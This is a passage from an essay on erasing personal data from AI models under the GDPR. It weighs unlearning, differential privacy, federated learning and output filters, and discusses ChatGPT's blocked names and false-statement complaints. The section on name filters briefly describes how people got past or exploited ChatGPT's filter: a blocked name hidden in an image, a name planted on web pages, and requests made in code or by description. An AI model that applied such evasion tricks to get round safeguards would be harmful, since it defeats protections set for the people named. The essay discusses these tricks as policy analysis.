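Even then, two problems remain. First, the EDPB's test of whether a model is anonymous has to be met for every person, but the audits described here report averages over many records. The readout of Song and colleagues could show that a model was risky but not whose data would come back, so neither method can assure the claimant about her own record. Second, both November audits compare the model before and after deletion, so the company has to keep the old model, with her data in it, until the check is over. Once it destroys the old model, nobody can repeat the check. A regulator could set a short period for the audit and order the company to delete the old model at the end of it, accepting that the case could not be reopened.

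Approximate unlearning may protect people better than doing nothing between retraining runs, so regulators need not treat it as worthless, but the evidence does not yet support calling it erasure.

### One request after another

Most experiments delete only one batch of records, while a company with many users gets requests all the time. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu and colleagues gave a 6-billion-parameter model 100 deletion requests in a row, using six methods at three strengths each. In all 18 runs, either accuracy on the deleted text fell by less than two points, so the model had forgotten almost nothing, or accuracy on the kept text fell by at least nine points, often to nearly zero. At the highest strength, gradient ascent reduced accuracy on both to 0%, and further training could not repair the model. At the lower strengths, retraining on the deleted text restored the lost accuracy,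 sometimes to above its original level.

When a company deletes people's data from a model one request at a time, each edit starts from a model that earlier edits have weakened, so the damage adds up. Later deletions can also undo earlier ones by changing the same parameters. Recent work has begun to measure this. For example, *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* tests forgetting across all requests so far, not only the latest. Auditing also gets harder. If the company compares each model only with the previous one, it can miss small traces of deleted data that accumulate over many edits. Comparing each model with the original would require the company to keep a model that contains the data of everyone who has asked for deletion.

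The keyboard company in the earlier example receives about 41 requests a day, so it would reach 100 edits in less than three days if it handled them one by one. With quarterly batches of about 3,750 people, or 0.25% of the contributors, reaching 100 edits would take 25 years. The company could also start each quarter's edit from its last fully retrained model and remove everyone who has asked since that retraining, so that no edit builds on another. The forget set would grow until the next retraining, but after a year it would still be only 1% of the contributors, the same share as in TOFU's smallest task.

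## Limiting each person's influence during training

The difficulties of unlearning would disappear if the finished model were almost the same with or without any one person's data. The company could then answer the keyboard user by deleting her 400 sentences from its dataset and leaving the model alone. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee of this kind, and a company has to build it in during training. The loss of accuracy ranges from almost none to severe, depending on the model.

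### The guarantee

Chen, Afonja and colleagues (2026) give the standard definition in *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning*. A training procedure M has the guarantee if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models:

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the odds of any result, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for exceptions. If both were zero, the model could not depend on the data at all, so every useful model has an ε above zero. As with certified deletion, an observer who starts out 50% sure that a record was in the data could become at most 73% sure at ε = 1, leaving δ aside. The limit rises to 88% at ε = 2 and 99.3% at ε = 5.

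A model trained with differential privacy in effect already meets the standard for certified deletion of any one record, with the same ε, so it needs no change when one record is deleted.

The guarantee also holds however people modify the model later, as long as they do not use the training data again. For example, rounding a privately trained model's parameters cannot weaken the guarantee, whereas rounding can bring deleted text back in an unlearned model.

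### Clipping and noise

The usual method is a modified form of ordinary training called DP-SGD. Each step goes like this:

1. Pick a random batch of examples.
2. Work out the gradient for each example separately.
3. Shrink any gradient longer than a fixed length C until its length is C, and leave the others alone. This is called clipping.
4. Add the clipped gradients together, then add random noise in proportion to C.
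5. Divide by the size of the batch and update the parameters.

In symbols, with B examples in the batch:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − (η/B) · (Σ clip(∇ℓ(θₜ; x)) + noise), where clip(g) = g / max(1, ‖g‖/C)

Clipping limits the effect of any one example, and the noise hides what is left. Suppose the clipping limit, C, is 1. An ordinary sentence with a gradient of length 0.5 passes through unchanged, while a very odd one with a gradient of length 10 has that gradient cut to length 1. Unusual data therefore lose influence even before the program adds noise.

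Every step leaks a little, so a program keeps a running total of ε. According to Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, the noise each update needs is roughly proportional to:

C · √(T · ln(1/δ)) / (n · ε)

For a fixed number of training steps, halving the privacy parameter ε doubles the noise, and doubling the number of examples halves it. The effect of more data probably explains why extra users improved SwiftKey's keyboard model mainly when Microsoft trained it with differential privacy.

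### One record is not one person

The definition does not specify what counts as a record. It could be a sentence, a document, or everything one person contributed, and the same ε gives a very different privacy guarantee in each case.

Google's VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters, has a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 with δ of about one in nine billion. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) defines a record as a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. Someone who wrote a long blog may have ten sequences in the data. Under group privacy, a rule stated in *On the Price of Privacy for Language Identification and Generation* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), ε is multiplied by the number of records that change, so that person's guarantee is only ε = 20. The odds could then shift by a factor of 485 million, and δ grows to about one in 120, which is close to no guarantee.

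Repeated documents weaken the privacy guarantee further because it treats each copy as a separate record. Google's training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources. The guarantee for a woman with a single page on the web might therefore be as weak as ε = 14.

These are worst cases, and actual leaks seem to be much smaller. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each repeated between 1 and 50 times, in data used to further train four small language models. They then gave the trained models the words that came before each item and asked for the rest. After ordinary training, Meta's Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters supplied 16% of the items that had appeared five times, 64% of those that had appeared ten times, and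 all of those that had appeared 50 times. Clipping without noise delayed the leak, but the model still supplied every item that had appeared 50 times. With clipping and noise at ε = 5 per record, none of the four models supplied any item in 9,600 attempts.

For an item with 50 copies, the formal guarantee is ε = 250, which is effectively no guarantee, so the noise evidently protects people more than can be proved. But a regulator who relied on this result would be trusting a test of particular attacks, which the guarantee was supposed to make unnecessary. Private training also protects only the data used in it. In the same experiment, Noor and colleagues trained VaultGemma further without noise, and it output 46% of the items that had appeared 50 times.

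### What privacy costs a language model

VaultGemma's scores show how much accuracy Google gave up to protect all 13 trillion tokens of its training data. Sinha and colleagues compared the model with Google's ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size and with OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
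| Choosing the likeliest continuation of a passage | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Questions about social situations | 46.2 | 49.3 | no score |
| Trivia | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The VaultGemma paper concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier. VaultGemma performs worse than Gemma 3, but some of the gap may come from its use of the older Gemma 2's data and methods rather than from private training. The gap is largest on trivia questions, which depend on facts that may appear in only a few places in the training data.

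VaultGemma showed no memorisation in a test with about a million samples of its training text. Its developers gave the model 50 tokens from each sample and checked whether it reproduced the next 50 exactly or nearly. All the ordinary Gemma models in the comparison reproduced some of the text.

By contrast, removing the pages of websites that refuse AI crawlers barely changed a similar model's average score. The tests and models differ, so the comparison is rough, but protecting everyone in advance seems to reduce a general language model's accuracy far more than honouring every likely deletion request. The case for private training therefore has to rest on sparing the company from retraining and protecting people who never make a request.

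Companies can also apply differential privacy only during fine-tuning, when they train a model further on sensitive data. Noor and colleagues measured how this affected scores on a test in which the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. Guessing would score about 33%.

| Model | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 79.5% | 48.3% | 46.2% |
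| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 87.2% | 79.6% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 80.6% | 72.9% | 72.0% |
| VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | 59.9% | 37.7% | 36.3% |

Weakening the privacy guarantee from ε = 3 to ε = 8 recovered only a point or two of accuracy. The starting model matters more, since Llama lost 33 points and Gemma 3, a model of the same size, lost fewer than 9. Some of the loss may be avoidable. In a matched set of runs at ε = 5, where Llama lost almost as much, each update averaged only 64 examples, which does little to dilute the noise. VaultGemma's updates averaged about 518,000.

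Private training can also make a model state more falsehoods. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI topics mostly too recent to have been in its original training data. They then had it write articles on those topics and checked the claims. Without private training, 37.7% of the claims were correct. With it, the share fell to 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, the latter no better than the 32.9% GPT-J scored before fine-tuning. Human raters found the same pattern in a smaller sample.

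These are differences of a few points, and on the AI topics the drop at ε = 16 was not statistically significant when every topic counted equally. But the noise spread the model's probabilities over more of the possible next words, including wrong ones, and the model wrote false claims in place of facts it had failed to learn. A fact had to recur several times in the data before a privately trained model learned it. A method that keeps a chatbot from repeating a true fact about a private person could therefore make it more likely to invent a false one, and CNIL counts false statements about a person among the harms it weighs.

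### Rare cases lose the most

Feldman's theorem implies that a model must remember some one-off examples to be as accurate as possible, but differential privacy is designed to prevent that. Zhang, Xie and colleagues analysed this conflict for a simple two-layer network. They derived upper limits on its error and found that the limit rises faster with noise for unusual cases than for cases in general. This does not prove that the errors themselves differ, but their experiments suggest that they do. On handwritten digits and small photographs, models trained in the ordinary way did about equally well on typical and unusual test pictures, while models trained with differential privacy at ε = 8 did markedly worse on the unusual ones.

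Differential privacy therefore reduces the influence of every rare record in the dataset roughly as much as withdrawing that record would. If the patient with the rare drug reaction lets the hospital use her record, and the hospital trains its model with a strong guarantee for each patient, her consent does almost nothing for the next person with that reaction. The model would need records from several such patients to learn the pattern. Deletion on request removes only the records of people who ask, so it does much less harm to the model's performance on rare cases.

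### Learning the general part from public data

Differential privacy reduces a model's accuracy less if the model has little left to learn from the sensitive data. A developer can first train the model on public data without noise, then apply differential privacy only when training on the sensitive records. This works better when the public data closely resemble the private data, but developers often mix all the available public sources equally.

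Chen and colleagues found a better mixture of public data without weakening the privacy guarantee. They used a small part of the sensitive data, with clipping and noise, to choose how much weight to give each public source, and kept the rest for fine-tuning. Each record went into only one stage, so the overall ε is the larger of the two stages' values, not their sum.

They tested this on chest X-rays with 14 kinds of finding, scoring how reliably the model ranked patients with a finding above those without, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At ε = 1, the better mixture raised the average score by up to 0.037. They also trained a language model on about 80,000 emails sent by 148 employees of the energy company Enron, with a guarantee that covered all of a person's emails together. At ε = 1, perplexity, where lower is better, fell from 19.9 to 16.8.

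The X-ray test used other hospitals' X-rays as its public data, with the patients' identities removed, and those patients get no guarantee. The method shifts the privacy risk to people whose data someone has classed as public, as certified deletion from linear models did with Instagram photographs. The Enron test left out received and forwarded emails because they contain several people's words. A guarantee for each author covers what she wrote but may not cover what her colleagues wrote about her.

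In theory, a privacy guarantee may not slow some kinds of learning. Li and colleagues studied an abstract task in which a learner picks from a list of candidate languages the one that best fits a sample. With any fixed ε, the error shrinks essentially as fast as it does without privacy as the sample grows, because many examples support the answer and no single one can change it. Learning to produce new valid sentences can be slower under the strictest form of the guarantee.

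### Training on phones

Google's keyboard is the best evidence that privacy can be cheap. It combines differential privacy with federated learning, which leaves the raw data on people's own devices. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020) describe a round of training in *Federated Unlearning*:

1. The participants, such as phones or hospitals, download the current model from a central server.
2. Each one trains it briefly on its own data.
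3. Each sends the resulting change in the parameters, called an update, back to the server.
4. The server averages the updates, applies the average to the model, and starts the next round.

In *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023) present federated learning as a way to keep what people type on their own phones. Google then has no central store of messages to lose. But the model still learns from every phone, and a phrase that one person types repeatedly can end up in its parameters, just as it could if Google had collected the text. The updates that phones send can also leak text. In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) recovered the words people had typed, and largely their order, from updates to Gboard's next-word model, even when the phones added noise.

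Google responded by protecting both the updates and the model. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets the server see only the sum of many phones' updates. It slows training, and Google had used it for only two of the more than twenty models described in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). All of those models have a differential privacy guarantee, which Google now requires for every new neural language model in the keyboard.

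Each round used at least 6,500 phones. The system clipped each phone's whole update and added noise seven times as large as the biggest update it allowed. The noise therefore hides any one phone's typing, but a habit shared by all 6,500 can produce a combined update several hundred times larger than the noise. A timer kept each phone out of training for two to six days after it took part, because repeated participation weakens the guarantee.

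In live tests in US English, Indian English and Brazilian Portuguese, users accepted the private models' suggestions between 0.4% less often and 0.2% more often than those of earlier neural models trained without privacy protection. The private models had also trained on public web text, which may hide a small loss in quality. In five European languages, they replaced older models that counted word sequences, and matched the words people typed 8% to 12% more often. A company can subtract one person's data exactly from the older kind of model. A keyboard needs to know what people commonly type, and hardly any of that comes from one person, so noise does much less harm here than on a trivia test.

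The published guarantees are weaker than the results might suggest. For the models that rank candidate words during typing, ε ranged from 5.1 to 9.6 for each phone, and it doubles for someone with two phones. The Russian model, with about 6.6 million phones, had the strongest guarantee, and the model for Portugal, with about 0.8 million, had the weakest. Smaller language communities tend to get less protection.

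### Removing a participant afterwards

If a participant in federated learning leaves, the server cannot retrain the model on its own because it never held the data. It would have to ask everyone else to repeat the whole process. Researchers have looked for shortcuts, which *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026) sorts by whether they remove a whole participant, some of a participant's records, or an entire category of data.

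Liu and colleagues proposed the first method, FedEraser. During training, the server saves every participant's update at regular intervals. When a participant leaves, the server discards their updates and rebuilds the model from the remaining ones. It can't reuse the remaining updates unchanged, because they started from models that the departed participant had already influenced. Instead, the remaining participants briefly train the rebuilt model, and the server combines the direction of each new update with the length of the old one. In tests with 20 participants and four small datasets, the rebuilt models' accuracy differed from that of fully retrained models by 0.61% on average, and the method was about four times faster than full retraining.

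FedEraser did less well in later tests. *pFedUL* (2026) covers models in which each participant keeps a personalised part. In that setting, an adapted version of FedEraser lost 4 to 7 points of accuracy and left clear traces of the removed data, while the paper's own method came within 1.2 points of the accuracy of retraining. In *Not All Retained Clients Are Equal*, Nguyen and Pham (2026) ask only a few remaining participants to retrain, choosing those whose data are informative and least entangled with the departed participant's. This needed about 69% less communication and 60% less computation than full retraining.

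As with the deleted news articles, a model can unlearn a participant's data and still do well on it. In *FedCARE* (2026), a model that had unlearned one participant still classified 78.5% of that participant's photographs correctly, compared with 78.6% for a model retrained without them. Both models had learned the relevant patterns from other people's photographs. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* that a method should remove only what the departed participant alone supplied. Removing shared patterns as well would make the model worse, especially for the participants most like the one who left, and the model would relearn those patterns with further training anyway. Their argument fits the retraining definition of deletion, because a model retrained without the participant would still learn the shared patterns.

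Methods such as FedEraser suit a group of twenty hospitals better than a phone keyboard. FedEraser requires the server to store each participant's updates, but secure aggregation is designed to hide those updates, and Suliman and Leith were able to recover people's typing from them. It also requires the remaining participants to still have their data and be willing to train again. With millions of phones, limiting each one's influence from the start is more private and more practical.

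### Whether a guarantee can replace deletion

Engineers who work on federated unlearning tend to assume that the GDPR applies to trained models. *Computation and Communication Efficient Federated Unlearning via On-server Gradient Conflict Mitigation* (2026), for example, calls it "essential" to give participants a right to erasure even after their data has been used in training. If the GDPR does apply, a company with a privately trained model needs an argument for leaving the model unchanged when someone requests erasure.

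The company's best argument is that the model contains no personal data about the woman requesting erasure, so Article 17 does not apply to it. The company must still delete her sentences from any dataset it keeps. A guarantee of about ε = 1 for everything she contributed would be strong evidence that the model passes the EDPB's test for anonymity. VaultGemma's ε of 2 for each 750 words would not be enough alone, because it guarantees almost no protection to a person who contributed many pages. Google's keyboard falls somewhere between the two, and a regulator should want to see the results of attacks as well as the mathematical guarantee.

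A harder objection is that differential privacy's guarantee applies to one person at a time. Suppose 5,000 speakers of a minority language withdraw from the keyboard. The company can truthfully tell each of them that her data made almost no difference, but the model will still suggest words in their language because it learned them from the whole group. The guarantee for groups doesn't help, because ε grows with the size of the group. The company probably has the better legal case, because Article 17 covers data about an individual, and a vocabulary that 5,000 people share is not information about any one of them. But a person who withdrew because she did not want to help the company gains nothing, since differential privacy makes the continued use of her data harmless but does not end it.

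A model can reproduce a person's data even when an attacker cannot tell whether that data was used in training. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, 2026) leaves the training data unprotected and adds noise to a model's answers instead. The system kept 74% of the benefit of fine-tuning, and after a million tokens an attacker could guess whether a given record was in the data with at most 51% success. Yet when some copies of the model were forced to memorise a planted text, the system still produced it at about the same rate. An outsider could read the text but could not tell whether it came from the real training data. If the text contained a patient's diagnosis, the diagnosis would still be exposed, so a company that offers a guarantee in place of deletion should also have to show that the model does not reproduce the data.

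The losses in accuracy suggest when regulators should expect a guarantee of this kind under Article 25. Google's results make it hard for a large keyboard company to claim that differential privacy would ruin its product, so a company that skipped it and then objected to the expense of retraining would have a weak excuse. The developer of a general chatbot could cite VaultGemma's trivia score as a reason for not using it, and the makers of a diagnostic model could cite the effect on patients with rare conditions.

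## Blocking outputs instead of changing the model, and the problem of copies

A company cannot add differential privacy to a chatbot it has already trained. When someone asks for erasure, the easiest response is to leave the model alone and block answers about her. An output filter is a separate program that checks each answer before the user sees it and stops or edits any that match a rule. All other answers are as good as before.

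CNIL prefers general rules to lists of names. A program finds names and other identifying details in an answer (named entity recognition) and replaces them with neutral labels. This would suit the insurance model in CNIL's example, because an insurer can learn how similar claims ended without learning who made them. But a general chatbot has to be able to name politicians and authors, so its developer would need a blacklist of people who have objected. CNIL warns that a blacklist can reveal who is on it. If a chatbot will discuss every dentist in Lyon except one, a user can guess that she objected. CNIL therefore wants companies to keep the list secure and to measure how much the filter helps outsiders identify the people listed.

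### What a name filter costs other people

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off the conversation whenever certain names came up. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) traces the practice to Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had claimed that he went to prison for bribery, but he had actually exposed corporate misconduct. He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. By the middle of that year, the chatbot broke off whenever his name came up. Another blocked name belonged to Guido Scorza, then a board member of Italy's data-protection authority, who had used the right to be forgotten against ChatGPT, according to Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*. The name of Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, was blocked without his asking. He found that ChatGPT also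 failed on questions to which his name was the answer (Berkman Klein Center (2024)).

The list also included "David Mayer", a name OpenAI later said one of its tools had flagged by mistake. Hundreds or perhaps thousands of people have that name. Ars Technica points out that a teacher with a David Mayer in the class could not have used ChatGPT to sort the class list. If one of a thousand people who share a name asks for a block, the other 999 get a worse service. An average accuracy score would not show this, just as it barely shows the loss of a rare medical record.

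People could also use blocked names to disrupt ChatGPT. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, hid "David Mayer" in faint lettering in a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture. A website owner could similarly add a blocked name to a page to keep the chatbot from reading it.

A narrower rule would block Hood's name only when it appears near "prison" or "bribery". This would avoid affecting other people called Brian Hood, but it would also block true accounts of the scandal he exposed and miss the same false claim in different words or another language.

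### The comparison with search engines

The best argument for filters is that European law already accepts a similar remedy. Since *Google Spain*, search engines have had to delist results without being expected to rebuild their index or ranking software. Blocking a chatbot's answer ends the same kind of harm, probably within days, and leaves the model unchanged for everyone else. The comparison became a little stronger on 31 August 2026, when the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (Slaughter and May (2026)). That designation was made under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, so it does not settle how the GDPR applies.

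Delisting is much more precise than a name filter, though. A search engine has a list of links for each name and can remove one while keeping the rest. A chatbot developer has no such list, as OpenAI explained in a case described in the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025). In June 2023 someone asked OpenAI for a copy of all their personal data that it had used in training, and later complained to the Dutch regulator. OpenAI searched its training data for the person's verified email address and found nothing, but conceded that such a search could not find every mention of them. It promised to filter their verified details out of future training runs. The complainant did not answer the Irish commission's last message, so the commission treated the matter as settled, almost two years after the request. The settlement did not change any model OpenAI had already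 trained.

German judges have also distinguished chatbots from search engines because chatbots compose their own statements. On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court ruled on AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows with its search results. When users searched for two publishers' names with terms such as "fraud scheme", the overview began with "Yes" and described scams. Becker and Hill report in *German Court holds search engine operator liable for "AI Overview"* (2026) that the linked websites had never made these claims, so the publishers had nobody to sue except the search company. Earlier courts had spared search engines broad duties to check content because the internet would be unusable without search engines. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) reports that the Munich judges did not think AI summaries were indispensable in that way. Google has indicated it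 will appeal, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice is due to consider a related case from Hamm.

The ruling concerns false statements, not erasure, and it weakens the comparison with search engines more than the case for filters. The publishers won an order requiring Google to stop showing the text, which a filter could do. Google had argued that no order was necessary because the text had already stopped appearing, but the court granted one anyway. Google had not given the publishers the binding promise they wanted. A regulator who accepts a filter in place of erasure should also want a commitment it can enforce if the answer comes back, because a test that finds nothing today is little evidence of what a later version will show.

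### Invented facts and the complaints against OpenAI

noyb has filed two complaints against OpenAI over false statements. The first, in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024) reports that OpenAI refused his request to correct or erase the data, saying that correction was impossible. The second, in March 2025, concerned a private person. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was, and it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year sentence (Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* (2025)). None of this was true. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) relies on Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, which requires personal data to be accurate.

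Neither case has produced a decision. The Austrian regulator concluded in September 2024 that it did not have sole authority to decide the first, and the Irish regulator passed it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025 (noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*). It was still pending in October 2026, according to noyb's list of its cases, *Artificial Intelligence*. The Norwegian complaint has also gone to Ireland, whose regulator has led on OpenAI since the company set up an Irish subsidiary in February 2024 (Mondaq). The last entry in noyb's log of that case is an update from the Irish regulator on 30 June 2025, and the case was still pending in late November 2026.

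A filter compares best with retraining when the model invents facts. Presumably no web page called Holmen a murderer, so there is no record to delete. A model retrained without any mention of him could still make up an answer about him, and might do so more readily because it had less information. A filter blocks the accusation whether the model learned it from its training data or invented it.

However, a filter can't correct inaccurate data, which Article 16 of the GDPR gives people a right to have done. For the public figure who wanted his birthday corrected, a filter would only stop the chatbot from giving a date. noyb's complaint suggests that the chatbot could instead tell users when it lacks the information. This would protect people who have never complained, and it needs no list of names. But the developer would have to train the model to do it, and no such training works on every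 question.

OpenAI has since updated the model that produced the story about Holmen, but noyb argues that the false data may remain inside it. The group wants the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model. The evidence on unlearning suggests that fine-tuning might also hide the story without removing it, so the order could give Holmen less than it appears to.

The data remain in the model after filtering. When ChatGPT did not process the blocked names, OpenAI's API, through which other companies' software uses its models, still handled them normally because the filter applied only to ChatGPT. Even within one product, a user might get around a filter by asking for a person's details in code or by describing the person without naming them.

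### One request in a chain of companies

The other weakness of a filter is that the company running it may not have the only copy of the model. Veale and colleagues noted in 2018 that companies were starting to trade models instead of data, partly because data-protection law restricts the sale of data. Some rent out access to a model over the internet, and others hand over the model itself.

Suppose a developer trains a language model on web pages, and the model memorises a sentence giving a woman's name and diagnosis. A distributor offers the model for download. A software firm fine-tunes it to answer customers' questions, and a broadband company hosts the result as its help chatbot. A customer gets the woman's diagnosis out of the chatbot and tells her.

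She writes to the broadband company, the only one of the four she has heard of. It can add a filter quickly, but it can't retrain the model because it never had the original training data. Everyone else who downloaded the model still has a copy containing her diagnosis. She could try to trace the model back to its developer, but Grasshoff and colleagues report that companies in these chains typically know only their immediate neighbours. Even if she knew to start with the developer, it could retrain the model but might never have heard of the software firm or the broadband company. Grasshoff and colleagues call such untraceable descendants "models in the dark", and each one puts her data in the hands of another organisation.

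She may also be pursuing the wrong company. CNIL points out that an answer can come from a document collection attached to the model. If the diagnosis came from the broadband company's own customer files, the model's developer has nothing to erase.

### Telling the others

The GDPR addresses copies, and the developer's duties depend on how it released the model. If the developer offers the model only as an online service, it has one model to update, and a filter can block outputs about the person requesting erasure for every user, as long as it covers all the company's products.

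If the developer has given the model to particular customers, Article 19 requires it to tell each of them about the erasure, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The person who requested the erasure can also ask who those customers are. If the developer retrains the model, the same customers should get the new version.

If anyone can download the model, Article 17(2) requires the developer to take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to tell other controllers that the person has asked them to erase copies of her data. Grasshoff and colleagues note that no equivalent duty exists for corrections. Someone in Holmen's position, whose complaint is that a statement is false, would therefore have a weaker claim to have other controllers informed.

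The network traffic that updates would require, which worries Grasshoff and colleagues, seems a minor problem when a model has a limited set of customers. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. Sending it to 10,000 customers at an illustrative €0.05 per gigabyte would cost €8,000. But people have downloaded Meta's Llama more than a billion times. If each download were a separate copy of that size, replacing them all would cost €800 million. Many of the downloads are repeats, but the developer does not know which ones, or where the other copies are.

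Even a notice that arrives does not delete anything. A company that receives one has to decide what its own duties are, and the GDPR does not apply to someone who runs the model at home for purely personal purposes. If the notice names the woman, thousands of strangers learn that the old version contains something she wants hidden, but if it doesn't, they can't check whether their own models still reproduce it. Publishing a corrected version adds to the risk of exposure, because outsiders can then compare it with the old one.

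The corrected version would not fix the software firm's model either, because the firm built it from the old parameters and would have to repeat its fine-tuning on the new ones. Grasshoff and colleagues suggest that published models could include an update mechanism like the one in ordinary software, though they expect bandwidth and enforcement to be obstacles. The mechanism would help with companies that want to comply but do little about anyone who switches it off. People could also switch off a filter shipped with the model.

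### When blocking is a reasonable answer

Blocking is reasonable when the harm comes from what a service tells its users and the company controls every route to the model. That covers most invented statements about people, as long as the filter targets the false claim and doesn't block answers about everyone with the same name. It also covers phone numbers, which a program can recognise exactly and few other people will need. If a model has memorised someone's diagnosis and its developer keeps the model on its own servers, a filter is a fair stopgap until the next retraining. The developer should commit to a date for that retraining, because otherwise it has little reason to do more than filter.

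Blocking outputs is not a reasonable answer for a model that people can download. The Digital Omnibus would let companies keep leftover sensitive data that they cannot delete if they keep it out of outputs and away from third parties, and a developer that publishes its model's parameters can promise neither. Banning such releases would also have a drawback for privacy, because a hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own computers need not send patients' records to anyone. A better rule would require developers to do more before release, including removing identifying details from the training data and testing for memorisation, because they cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

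Blocking also doesn't help the keyboard user who wants to withdraw her 400 sentences. The keyboard probably never suggested anything that would identify her, so there is no output to block. She objects that the company still benefits from her typing after she withdrew consent, and a filter doesn't change that.
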